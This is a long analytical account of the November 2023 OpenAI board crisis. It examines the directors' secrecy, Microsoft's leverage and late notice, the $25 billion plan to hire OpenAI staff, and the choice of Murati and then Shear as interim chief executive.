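As far as is publicly known, the directors had no outside critic of their plan. Their lawyers could tell them whether they were allowed to dismiss Altman, but somebody who had replaced a chief executive before would have asked what they would do if Murati refused, what employees would think about their shares, who would speak to employees on Friday afternoon, and what that person could say. Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that boards need a mix of experience for problems such as handling big partners and employees. OpenAI's board had three empty seats, so it had less of that experience to draw on.

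An outsider to review the plan was hard to find because so many experienced people in technology knew Altman. D'Angelo had interviewed Bret Taylor for a board seat earlier in 2023. McCauley recalled, in the deposition extracts published by Heath, that Taylor may himself have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a concern. The directors would have done better to look outside Silicon Valley, as D'Angelo did on Tuesday 21 November when he suggested Lawrence Summers for the new board. Four weeks earlier, a retired chief executive or an experienced director from another industry could have read the plan under a confidentiality agreement and told the four directors where it was weak.

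They also had no ally ready to defend the decision inside the company. According to a passage from Hagey's book quoted by Reece (2025), the directors "had banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a permanent chief executive. They felt they could not reveal how much of their evidence had come from her. That was a reason to keep her name from the staff, but as Mowshowitz points out, it does not explain why they were not open with Murati herself. By Thursday evening she already knew most of what they were keeping secret.

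Third, the directors lacked prepared answers, because no executive had helped to write any. Executives who knew little about the decision then had to explain it to everyone else. Lightcap's memo to staff on Saturday gave no details of what had led to the firing, and he wrote that employees were probably feeling "confusion, sadness, and perhaps some fear", according to Fortune (2023). The company also told staff that the firing had not resulted from malfeasance or from anything related to its financial, business, safety or security practices. WilmerHale later found much the same, but because the company did not explain what Altman had done, its statement made the dismissal look arbitrary.

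Announcing the firing on a Friday afternoon made this worse. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that the timing left no room for conversations that might have reassured employees, and that it "just looks fishy".

Secrecy caused only part of this trouble, since the four directors could have drafted answers on their own. But people who agree with one another have difficulty predicting the hardest questions, and only Sutskever had to face the staff every day.

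### Telling a few people hours before

The directors could have taken a middle course between telling almost nobody and consulting widely by signing the papers first and then briefing a few people in the hours before the announcement.

Before the four directors signed, a leak might have lost them Sutskever's vote and ended the plan. A leak afterwards would have done much less harm. If the removals took effect at once, the board had four members left, and under the 2016 bylaws reversing the decision at a meeting of all four would have taken three votes, so Sutskever could no longer reverse it alone. When he changed sides on Monday, the three independent directors still had a majority, but they gave way to pressure from outside the boardroom.

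The directors had most of a day between the vote on Thursday afternoon and the call with Altman on Friday. As far as is known, they told nobody at the company except Murati in that time. On Friday morning they could have spoken privately to Kwon and Lightcap, who would have to deal with the legal and business consequences within hours. Both might have objected, and one of them might have phoned Altman. But a private objection from Kwon would have been easier to handle than the one he made that afternoon in front of about 15 executives, and the directors would have learned which arguments to expect. Whether to tell Microsoft too was a separate and larger decision.

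A leak on Thursday night would still have done some harm. Altman could have started calling investors and employees half a day earlier, and his version of events might have come out first. Losing the chance to speak first would have been serious if the directors had had a strong public case ready, but they said so little in their announcement that they gained little from it.

By telling senior executives a few hours before the announcement, the directors could have learned how they would react. If Murati would not defend the decision, or if Kwon and Lightcap threatened to resign, the directors could still have changed the announcement's wording, delayed it for a day or looked for another interim chief executive. A few hours would not have been enough to win over people who admired Altman, and short notice can make people feel used. But this middle course seems clearly better than what the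 directors did, even allowing for a substantial chance of a leak in the final hours. It would have worked best if they had also confided in one outside adviser weeks earlier.

### Demoting Brockman

Sutskever told Brockman the news on a separate call, according to an unsigned account on the website Neuron Makers. The two were close, and Sutskever had officiated at Brockman's wedding at OpenAI's office in 2019. Fan and Nguyen note that Brockman lost his board seat and the chairmanship but kept his job as president. He quit the same day.

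The directors had sound reasons to remove Brockman from the board. Under the 2016 bylaws, they could not have dismissed Altman in writing while Brockman was still a director, because Brockman would have had to sign. He had also backed Altman's attempt to remove D'Angelo in April, and as a director he would have heard everything the others said about Altman and the search for a successor. They did not need to remove him to keep a majority. Without Altman, the board would have had five members, and the three independent directors could have outvoted Brockman and Sutskever if Sutskever had changed sides.

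It is harder to see why they expected Brockman to stay at the company. He had co-founded it with Altman, and the announcement of Altman's removal would also say that Brockman was losing his chairmanship, without stating any fault. The plan also required him to work under Murati. Mowshowitz writes that one of Murati's complaints about Altman's management was that Brockman reported to her but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Sutskever had written a memo criticising Brockman, so at least one of the four knew the arrangement would be difficult even if Brockman accepted it.

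The directors presumably wanted to avoid losing two leaders in one day, and they had made no public case for dismissing Greg Brockman. But they lost him anyway, and on worse terms, since the staff letter on Monday listed his removal from the board as a grievance alongside Altman's firing.

Firing Brockman would probably have angered the staff even more. Keeping him on the board and outvoting him would have spared him the public demotion, but it would have required a formal meeting with notice and given Altman a source on the board. Removing him from the board while offering to let him keep his job was a reasonable choice, as long as the directors assumed he would probably quit. They could have decided on Thursday who would take over his work and what Murati would tell his colleagues if he resigned before the end of Friday.

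## Giving Microsoft and the investors no warning

Microsoft had more power than anyone else outside OpenAI to undo the dismissal. The directors could have worked this out from contracts OpenAI had signed. Yet nobody at Microsoft heard about the plan until Murati phoned shortly before the announcement.

### What Microsoft held in November 2023

OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of that computing, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's competition regulator, the CMA. OpenAI could not easily have moved elsewhere, because specialised chips were scarce worldwide. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, pointed out that Nadella could threaten to cut off the supply. OpenAI might have had a legal claim against Microsoft, but the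 damage would have been done before its lawyers could get to court. There is no public evidence that Nadella made such a threat.

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money. Microsoft had committed $13 billion, but *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that it had not yet delivered most of the latest and largest part. Microsoft was providing that part in instalments, many of them in computing instead of cash. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. By late 2023 it was taking in about $80 million a month, but its costs had grown too, and Kahn thought it was unclear whether the company could keep going without Microsoft's payments.

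Microsoft's third asset was a licence to OpenAI's technology, which excluded AGI. If the partnership broke down, Microsoft could keep running the existing models on its own servers. It also had the right to place up to 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. A break would therefore have hurt OpenAI almost immediately, while Microsoft could have managed for some time.

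These assets made Microsoft a far more dangerous recruiter than Google or a new startup. Researchers who left for another employer would have had to leave their models behind and wait for chips. At Microsoft they could expect plenty of computing power and a licence to much of their earlier work. On Monday 20 November, after Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that moving the team to Microsoft might delay its work by only four to six months.

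Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, whose models it had built into Windows, Office and its programming tools. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had taken on "a massive dependency" by outsourcing so much of its core development, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. He therefore had a strong interest in a calm change of leadership, which the directors could have used. But he also had an equally strong interest in keeping the people who built the models, whoever employed them.

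### No seat and no vote

The CMA found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI gave Microsoft the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board. Microsoft never used that right, and the 2023 agreement did not include it.

The remaining rights were mostly protections that investors usually ask for. The 2019 agreement required OpenAI to get investors' approval for "Major Decisions", and Microsoft had an effective veto because it had supplied 85 percent of the money. GeekWire's list of those decisions includes changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution, but not the choice of chief executive. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board.

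The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019 without controlling it. The events of November 2023 fit that conclusion well, because Microsoft could not stop the board from voting to fire Altman but could make the decision very hard to sustain.

### When Microsoft found out

The accounts of how much notice Microsoft received differ:

- A person familiar with the events said that Microsoft learned "only a minute before the public", according to Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023).
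- Murati phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, according to GeekWire's account of the court filings.
- The CMA, which had access to internal documents from both companies, put the notice at less than an hour.
- Nadella testified that he had no prior knowledge of the firing. According to Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city*, somebody pulled him out of a meeting to tell him after the fact.

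Most of these accounts fit together. The directors told Altman at about noon, so Murati probably called at around 11:45. Brockman wrote that evening that he joined his own call at 12:23 and that OpenAI published its announcement at around the same time. Microsoft had less than an hour's warning whether he was right, which would make it roughly half an hour, or the announcement went out as soon as Altman's call began, which would make it about 15 minutes. Nadella's testimony also fits, because the directors had voted the previous afternoon and the decision was final by the time he heard of it. Only the figure of one minute looks wrong. It came from an unnamed person on the first weekend and may have just meant "no time at all".

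Who made the call matters more than exactly how many minutes' notice it gave. Murati, the new interim chief executive, had known of the decision for less than a day and could not explain the directors' reasons or answer for them. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck", and a listener could easily conclude that she did not support the decision.

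### What Nadella wanted to hear

Nadella told the jury that a director should have contacted him before the firing, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". He called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get the directors to explain their reasons clearly, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He suspected that jealousy had played a part.

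The evidence from that weekend supports Nadella on both points, although Microsoft, as a defendant accused of helping to betray a charity, had an interest in appearing surprised and uninvolved. Nobody has produced a message showing that he knew earlier, and D'Angelo gave him only generalities when they spoke by phone on Friday. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's first concern was whether the directors had found fraud, a security problem or some other serious misconduct. D'Angelo ruled out those explanations, which would have made Nadella keep his distance from Altman, but offered no other.

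Microsoft then got its information from people other than the directors. The CMA found that after the firing the company had "minimal direct communication" with them and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. By 7:31 on Sunday morning, Scott had emailed Microsoft's communications chief an explanation, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". This was partly true, but it left out everything D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had seen for themselves, which they could have told Microsoft in one phone call.

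### From a text message to a new company

On Saturday at 7:42 a.m., less than a day after the firing, Nadella texted Altman to ask whether he was free. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Call when done. I have one idea," Nadella wrote. The messages do not show what the idea was. At 8:25 that evening, Nadella forwarded Altman a note from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

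Microsoft was still publicly on good terms with OpenAI under the board. Lightcap told staff the same day that Microsoft "remains fully committed to our partnership". But before the Sunday talks with the directors began, Nadella had privately given Altman an alternative to returning to OpenAI, which made it easier for Altman to refuse a compromise.

Nadella made the offer public at 11:53 p.m. on Sunday, after the board had chosen Shear. Robison (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Microsoft also stayed committed to OpenAI. Trading in New York would open less than seven hours later, and Nadella presumably wanted shareholders to have an answer by then. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella told interviewers on Monday that "surprises are bad" and called for changes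 to OpenAI's governance. At 6:31 on Tuesday morning, Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

Nadella has described all this as defensive. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he did not want the staff to start a separate company or "get picked off by these recruiters", and that he said he was trying to help the board "get control of their own employees". The first explanation is convincing, but the second is hard to reconcile with the offer, which gave those employees a safe way to defy the board. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and that the offer "changed the calculus for us".

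The CMA took a position between these two views, calling Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of Altman's return. It found that Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's support, but that his own efforts and those of the executives and staff also mattered.

### The $25 billion estimate

To hire OpenAI's staff on terms they would accept, Microsoft had to compensate them for the OpenAI equity they would leave behind. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, Lightcap, who was still OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Nadella later confirmed under oath that the figure was roughly $25 billion.

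OpenAI had about 770 employees. Shared equally, $25 billion would come to about $32 million each, and $29 billion to about $38 million. But the holdings were very unequal, so these averages are a poor guide to what a typical employee held. Sutskever's vested shares made up about a seventh of the $29 billion. If the 50 people with the most equity held half of the $25 billion, the other 720 would average about $17 million, and recent recruits would have had much less.

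It is also unclear what the money was meant to cover. Heath describes it as payment for employees' equity, and GeekWire as enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. Microsoft could have spread such payments over years. Any estimate also depended on how OpenAI's shares were valued, presumably close to the $86 billion valuation in the pending tender offer, which would have collapsed if everyone had left.

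Even so, the offer was believable. Microsoft was worth about $2.75 trillion at the time, so $25 billion was less than 1 percent of its value. Nadella said hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he most feared that they would "go to our competition".

### Investors with leverage over the staff

OpenAI's other backers included Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia, Tiger Global and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. They had much less direct power than Microsoft. According to Kahn, only Microsoft had put significant money and resources directly into OpenAI, and the venture firms had spent much of their money buying shares from employees and earlier investors.

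The pending tender offer gave the investment firms influence over OpenAI's staff. Thrive was due to lead the offer, and employees hoped to sell shares in it at the $86 billion valuation. Over the weekend, investors threatened to pull out. OpenAI itself would not have lost any income if they had, but its employees would have lost a chance to turn shares into cash, and they could blame the directors for it. Kahn saw on Sunday morning that this might lead many of them to quit, or threaten to, unless Altman returned. Investors also backed the effort to reinstate him, although Kahn thought that Microsoft was driving much of it.

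The directors could not have prevented this by briefing Thrive in advance. A buyer that learns a company is about to lose its chief executive will want to wait or pay less, and Thrive would have had good reason to phone Altman. But the directors could have prepared for questions about the sale. On Friday afternoon, somebody needed to tell employees whether it would go ahead and ask Thrive what it would need to complete the purchase, even at a lower price. There is no sign that the directors had arranged for either.

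### Did a nonprofit owe its investor any notice?

The directors had a principled case for not consulting Microsoft before they fired Altman. OpenAI's charter, as Fortune quoted it that week, states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Microsoft had accepted these terms when it invested, and ten months before the firing it had given up its right to a director. If the directors had needed Microsoft's approval to dismiss the chief executive, their biggest investor would in effect have had a vote.

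Judging by the public parts of the contracts, the directors were right that they owed Microsoft no notice. This is not certain, because the CMA redacted one of Microsoft's rights in its published decision, and Albergotti reported that it was unclear whether the sudden firing had breached OpenAI's contract. A lawyer with access to the agreements could have settled the question before the vote.

The directors could have told Microsoft without asking its permission, by signing the papers first and then phoning Nadella when he could no longer veto the decision. Even if they did not owe Microsoft a call, their duty to humanity was a reason to make one. They had chosen to pursue the mission through a company that ran on Microsoft's computers, and if Microsoft turned against them, they could lose both the company and their control over its technology.

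The surprise may also have done lasting harm. Altman had asked Nadella for billions more in the autumn of 2023, and Nadella seemed open to it until the firing left him "shocked and concerned", according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. Nobody can separate the effect of the short notice from that of the firing itself, but an investor who has been surprised once will tend to rely less on the company afterwards, whoever is running it.

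### A day, an hour or nothing

The comparison of the options depends on whether Microsoft would have warned Altman before the announcement and whether it would then have stayed neutral, meaning that it kept supplying OpenAI and made no offer to Altman or the staff during the following week. The numbers are rough judgements about what the directors could have expected beforehand.

| Option | Risk that Microsoft warns Altman | Chance that Microsoft stays neutral |
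|---|---|---|
| A day before, with reasons | About 50% | About 25% |
| An hour before, with reasons | About 15% | About 25% |
| No notice | None | About 10% |

At noon on Thursday, a day before the firing, the four directors had not yet voted, and warning Microsoft then could have cost them Sutskever's vote. Nadella would have wanted to consult Scott, Smith and his finance chief, and the obvious way to test the directors' story was to ask Altman about it. Nadella might have kept the secret if the directors had asked him to, since leaking it would have made Microsoft responsible for the consequences, but they had no good reason to risk the whole plan on his silence. An extra day would also have given Microsoft more time to prepare an alternative, so a day's notice would not have made Microsoft much more likely to stay neutral than an hour's notice with the same explanation.

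The board could have warned Microsoft an hour before the firing. The papers were signed by Friday morning, and a warning would have given Altman at most an hour's head start. Nadella would have had little time to call Altman, and little reason to while Nadella was still questioning the directors. Warning Microsoft at that point would have had almost no downside and could have more than doubled the chance that it stayed neutral.

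The directors' approach was closest to giving no notice, because Murati warned Microsoft only a few minutes ahead and without reasons. This removed the risk of a leak through Microsoft, but Nadella then had to form his view of the firing while customers were asking whether their products would keep working and Altman was the person most willing to talk to him.

Microsoft was unlikely to stay neutral even with notice, because Nadella mainly feared losing the people who built the models, and he would have feared it just as much after a courteous phone call. McCauley recalled that in a discussion with the directors after the firing, Nadella wanted to "restore things to as they had been", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. Both may be right, since he could prefer Altman's return without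 insisting on it. If staff had started to leave in large numbers, Microsoft would almost certainly have tried to hire them. Still, a good call could have given the directors a few more days, during which fewer people might have decided to leave.

The call would have needed to come from a director, probably D'Angelo, who ran a technology company. The GPT-4 approvals were the best example to give, because the two companies shared the safety panel and Nadella could have checked the story in Microsoft's own records. The directors would have been wise to leave out the test in India, where Microsoft itself had skipped the panel's review.

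Microsoft wanted more say in OpenAI's governance, and in December the new board gave it a non-voting observer seat. The old board could have offered that on Friday, along with regular briefings on the search for a chief executive. In return, it could have asked Nadella to support Murati publicly and to talk to the board before making any move of his own. A formal promise not to hire OpenAI's staff might have broken competition law, but Nadella had his own reasons to be careful about hiring them. The CMA opened its investigation three weeks later because of Microsoft's possible role in bringing Altman back.

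The timing of the announcement made an early call to Microsoft harder. Noon in San Francisco is 3 p.m. in New York, an hour before the stock market closes, so the call would have given Microsoft information that could move its share price while the market was open. The directors could have avoided most of that problem by phoning Nadella just after the market closed, at 1 p.m. in San Francisco, and then telling Altman and publishing the announcement at about 2 p.m.

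## Choosing an interim chief executive

The four directors had no permanent successor to Altman ready, so after the firing Microsoft, OpenAI's customers and its staff would be dealing with an interim chief executive. The directors appointed first Murati and then Shear, and neither prevented Altman's return.

Most interim chief executives only have to keep the company running until a permanent one arrives, because their predecessor left willingly and told everyone to carry on. After a forced removal, they also have to defend the decision to staff and partners and, most importantly, accept it themselves. They can disagree with the decision as long as they won't try to reverse it. An interim chief executive who wants the predecessor back can use the power to hire, speak and negotiate for the company to bring him back. The board can replace such a person, but a second change at the top within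 days makes the first look worse.

### Why the directors chose Murati

Murati had worked on AI products at Tesla and Leap Motion before she joined OpenAI in 2018. She became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020 and chief technology officer in 2022, and led the development of ChatGPT, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a November 2023 summary of the crisis. By 2023 she ran much of the company's daily business, according to Fortune (2024), which cited the Wall Street Journal. She was the obvious choice among the people left at the company because she knew both the research and the products and already dealt with Microsoft's executives.

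She also shared many of the directors' complaints and had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Her criticism dated back to at least 30 September 2022, the date on a document she apparently gave to Altman. Field quotes her as writing that "constant panic" about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and that she did not want to hear about Altman's concerns from others.

The directors evidently took such complaints as a sign that she would support his dismissal, but in 2022 she had asked only that Altman "get informed" before he intervened and propose changes through official channels. In her deposition she called her concerns "completely management related" and said she had been asking him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. An executive can have these concerns about her boss and still think the company is better off with him. Fortune also describes her as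 one of Altman's most trusted advisers, which helped her run the company in his absence but made it less likely that she wanted him gone.

Murati has stood by both her criticism of Altman and her support for his return. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked her under oath whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She also testified that he had undermined her and set executives against each other, yet she wanted him back. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, the live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reports her testimony that after his return he was still slow to decide and still told people what they wanted to hear. So she probably did not change sides that weekend out of doubt about her complaints.

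The directors had another reason to be careful: Murati did not want to be known as a source. When the New York Times later reported that she had complained to the board about Altman's management, she denied it, according to Fortune (2024). The directors could not have foreseen that denial, but they knew they were working hard to hide her part. Their plan relied on her, but they had not established whether she would tell the staff on Friday that she had seen the problems herself, which was the best thing she could have said.

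### What she agreed to on Thursday evening

The directors reached Murati on the evening of 16 November, a few hours after the vote, and she accepted the post. A text message she sent Altman on Sunday suggests the directors did not fully explain their reasons to her until the weekend.

The directors may have thought that Murati did not need an explanation because she had complained about Altman herself. But without one, she could not know which of her complaints had counted, what the directors had found out for themselves, or how much of it she could repeat. There is no sign that they agreed with her on a message to the staff, how long she would serve, or whether she could rehire anyone. She committed herself to little by accepting the title less than a day before the announcement.

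According to Field, Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. It is unclear when Murati set this condition. If she set it on Thursday, the directors announced her appointment without meeting it. If she set it only after the staff objected, she had accepted the job without working out what she would need to do it, and the directors had not asked her about this.

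Toner thought Murati did not see, "either willfully or not", that she herself had a pivotal part in legitimising the decision. This is fair, because the staff trusted Murati far more than the three outside directors, and nothing the directors published could have replaced her support. But she could only vouch for reasons she had heard, so the directors needed to go first, with a written account of what Altman had done and perhaps the promise of an outside investigation. Murati could then have added her own experience, but each side waited for the other to legitimise the decision.

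### How she used the job

By Saturday Murati had told the directors that she could not go on as interim chief executive, but she still held the post on Sunday and used it on Altman's behalf. Robison (2023) reported in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* that she planned to rehire both Altman and Brockman. She seems to have rehired Altman, who asked in a text message whether D'Angelo knew that she had done so. She replied that he did. It is not clear what job she gave Altman or whether the rehiring had any legal effect, but the directors had given her the powers of a chief executive, apparently without limiting whom she could employ.

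That message was one of 78 that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening until Monday morning, according to Field. Altman asked whether her meeting with the directors was going well or badly, because "satya and others" were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she answered. She told him that the directors did not want him to join the meeting and planned to have a new chief executive in place that night, a "rando twitch guy". She wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

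Field places this part of the exchange at around 2:30 on Monday morning, probably in universal time, which would be about 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco. It must have happened before 2:30 a.m. San Francisco time, because by then the board had announced Shear's appointment and Nadella had announced that he was hiring Altman. If it was Sunday evening, Murati was telling Altman about the directors' next move while they could still have changed it.

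In another of these messages she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. This suggests that they finally gave her a full explanation about two days after the announcement. It did not persuade her. By then she had spent a weekend working for his return, the executives had threatened to resign, and the directors were about to replace her. The same explanation might also have failed on Thursday night, but the directors would have learned that before they announced her appointment.

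Murati also wrote to Microsoft. She sent most of the messages between her and Nadella from 17 to 20 November. In one, she told him that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement the board issued on Sunday defending its decision. Early on Monday she texted Kevin Scott that they were close to getting the board to resign. Scott asked, "For real this time?" She replied that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the whole team, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers to "Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had founded a competitor that year.

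Murati's last request to Nadella shows that she saw her job as keeping the staff together, and by Sunday she believed this required Altman. An interim chief executive who concludes this should tell the board and step aside. Murati had told the directors on Saturday that she could not continue, but they left her in office for another day while they looked for a replacement. They could have withdrawn her hiring power in minutes, and they could have stopped discussing their plans in front of her.

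### Toner's account and Murati's

Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. Toner thought Murati was waiting to find out how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". McCauley recalled that Murati got cold feet when employees revolted, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a brief machine-written summary of a news article.

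Murati blames the directors. Robertson and colleagues quote her testimony that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about the firing. She also testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She repeated the point at a Bloomberg conference on 4 June 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, she said that OpenAI would probably have collapsed if Altman had not come back. In the words it quotes, however, she said that she had felt she must act quickly and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* also reports her saying that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement.

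The two women disagree mainly about who had to act, rather than about what happened. "Passive" describes Murati well on Friday, when she made no public case for the decision, but not on Sunday, when she was actively helping the other side. Toner probably overstates how much one person could have done. Murati could not have rescued the tender offer, and many employees admired Altman for reasons unrelated to her. But if she had told the executives on Friday afternoon that she had raised some of these problems herself and that she accepted the outcome, it would have been harder for them to present the directors with a united demand. With their own interim chief executive among the critics, the directors had only Sutskever to speak for them inside the company.

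Murati is right that the danger was real by Monday, when most of the staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to take them. Her account leaves out her part in creating it. Her name was first on the staff letter, and she had kept Altman informed throughout. In the letter, the staff complained that the directors had replaced her "against the best interests of the company", although she had already told the directors she did not want to stay. Nobody can test her claim about what would have happened without Altman, and both versions of it make her conduct look necessary.

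Her complaint about the process is stronger, because she was one of the people best placed to judge whether the directors had checked their facts, many of which came from her.

### The search over the weekend

The directors now had to find a second interim chief executive while negotiating with Altman about his return. That November, The Information reported that the board had approached four people about running the company.

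| Person | Background | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nat Friedman | Former chief executive of GitHub, Microsoft's service for programmers | Reportedly declined |
| Alex Wang | Chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies | Reportedly declined |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Declined, according to unnamed sources |
| Emmett Shear | Co-founder and former chief executive of Twitch | Accepted on Sunday 19 November |

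Gizmodo reported the first two refusals without giving reasons, but the job was unattractive. A candidate who asked around on Sunday would have heard that the executives wanted Altman back, that investors were pressing for his return, and that the directors might resign at any moment. Anybody who took the job could lose it within days and make many enemies in Silicon Valley. Because Friedman had run a Microsoft business, he might have reassured Nadella, but he would also have wanted to know what Nadella thought before accepting.

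The job would have looked better on Thursday, before the staff revolted and Microsoft took a side. The directors could also have prepared a list of names without revealing anything. Boards routinely ask who would take over if the chief executive fell ill or died, so the three independent directors could have asked Altman himself for a succession plan in September. He might well have named Murati, and they could then have cited his choice to the staff. They were also openly looking for new board members, which gave them an excuse for long conversations with experienced executives from other companies.

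### The talks with Anthropic

The board also approached Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues. According to The Information, he and others had worried that OpenAI was commercialising its technology too quickly. The publication reported that the board suggested merging the two companies, partly to persuade him to replace Altman.

Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner told the other directors on a board call, on Saturday or possibly Sunday, about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic that included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person. Anthropic's side expressed excitement but raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the talks ended after an "extremely" short time because of those difficulties, but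 he did not know what they were.

Accounts differ on who initiated the contact between OpenAI's board and Anthropic. Sutskever said he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. When his deposition became public, Toner replied in a post that she "wasn't the one" who had made the call happen, as quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. An agency report in TechCentral (November 2023) cited two people briefed on the matter, who said the board had approached Amodei. These accounts are compatible if D'Angelo or McCauley made the first contact, or if somebody outside the board did so on its behalf.

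They also disagree about how much the other directors liked the idea. Sutskever testified that they were "a lot more supportive" than he was, with Toner the most supportive of all. Toner disputed his recollection that anyone else had supported a merger. Yet in her own deposition she called the idea of Amodei as chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as quoted by Field and Lopatto in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Sutskever could not definitely remember anyone arguing for the merger. Most likely, the independent directors were willing to listen, and Sutskever, who hated the idea, mistook their willingness for support.

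Anthropic's side is known only from unnamed people. TechCentral's sources said that Amodei declined both the job and the merger. Sutskever also remembered a refusal, but said that Anthropic was excited at first. Both accounts would fit if Anthropic showed interest early and then refused, and a company that has turned down an offer has little reason to publicize its early interest.

Amodei knew OpenAI's technology, was likely to accept Altman's removal, and was the only candidate who could bring a team able to train large models if OpenAI's researchers left. Murati had just told the directors that she would not serve, and the other executives had said they might all resign, so it made sense to consider options that would have seemed absurd on Thursday.

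But he could hardly have defended the decision to the staff. Toner's paper praising Anthropic had caused a dispute weeks earlier, and handing OpenAI to Anthropic would have convinced many employees that the firing had been about Anthropic. OpenAI's lawyers were still exploring the connection in 2025, when they asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. Old quarrels would have made the decision even harder to defend. Sutskever's memo had a section on how Dario Amodei had once wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and another on friction between Daniela Amodei and Murati. Sutskever thought Dario's conditions had probably been unfair.

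Microsoft would also have objected, since Amazon and Google, its main competitors in cloud computing, were investing in Anthropic. A merger takes months of contract and regulatory work, while the directors needed someone to address the staff on Monday morning. Asking Amodei did little harm in itself, because he refused within days, but it took up the directors' time on the weekend when they had the least to spare. When the news came out on Monday, it gave their critics another reason to think they had no plan.

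### Why Shear, and what he was told

Shear had much weaker ties to OpenAI's past. He had belonged to the first group of founders at Y Combinator, started the company that became Twitch, sold it to Amazon for nearly $1 billion in 2014 and stepped down in early 2023. The directors never publicly explained why they chose him. Gizmodo assumed that they wanted somebody who feared AI, and Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) noted that he had publicly supported slowing its development. That position probably appealed to Toner and McCauley, but it can't have been the only reason, because the directors also asked Friedman and Wang, who were not known for such views. Shear also had experience running a large technology company, had no job at the time and was willing to accept the position.

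In a post printed in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), Emmett Shear wrote that he had received the call that same day and accepted after "just a few hours" and a talk with his family. He had been "happily avoiding full time employment" to look after his nine-month-old son. He wrote that the directors had "shared the situation" with him and that he had not made the decision lightly.

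Shear promised an independent investigation when he took over, as Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* reported. This was his best chance of getting the staff, who by then distrusted the directors, to listen to him. But the promise also showed them that he could not yet explain what had happened.

Employees did not give Emmett Shear a hearing. According to Gizmodo, they responded to the announcement on Slack, the company's internal chat, with an obscene emoji. By the time Axios profiled him on Monday, more than 500 had signed the staff letter, and more were signing.

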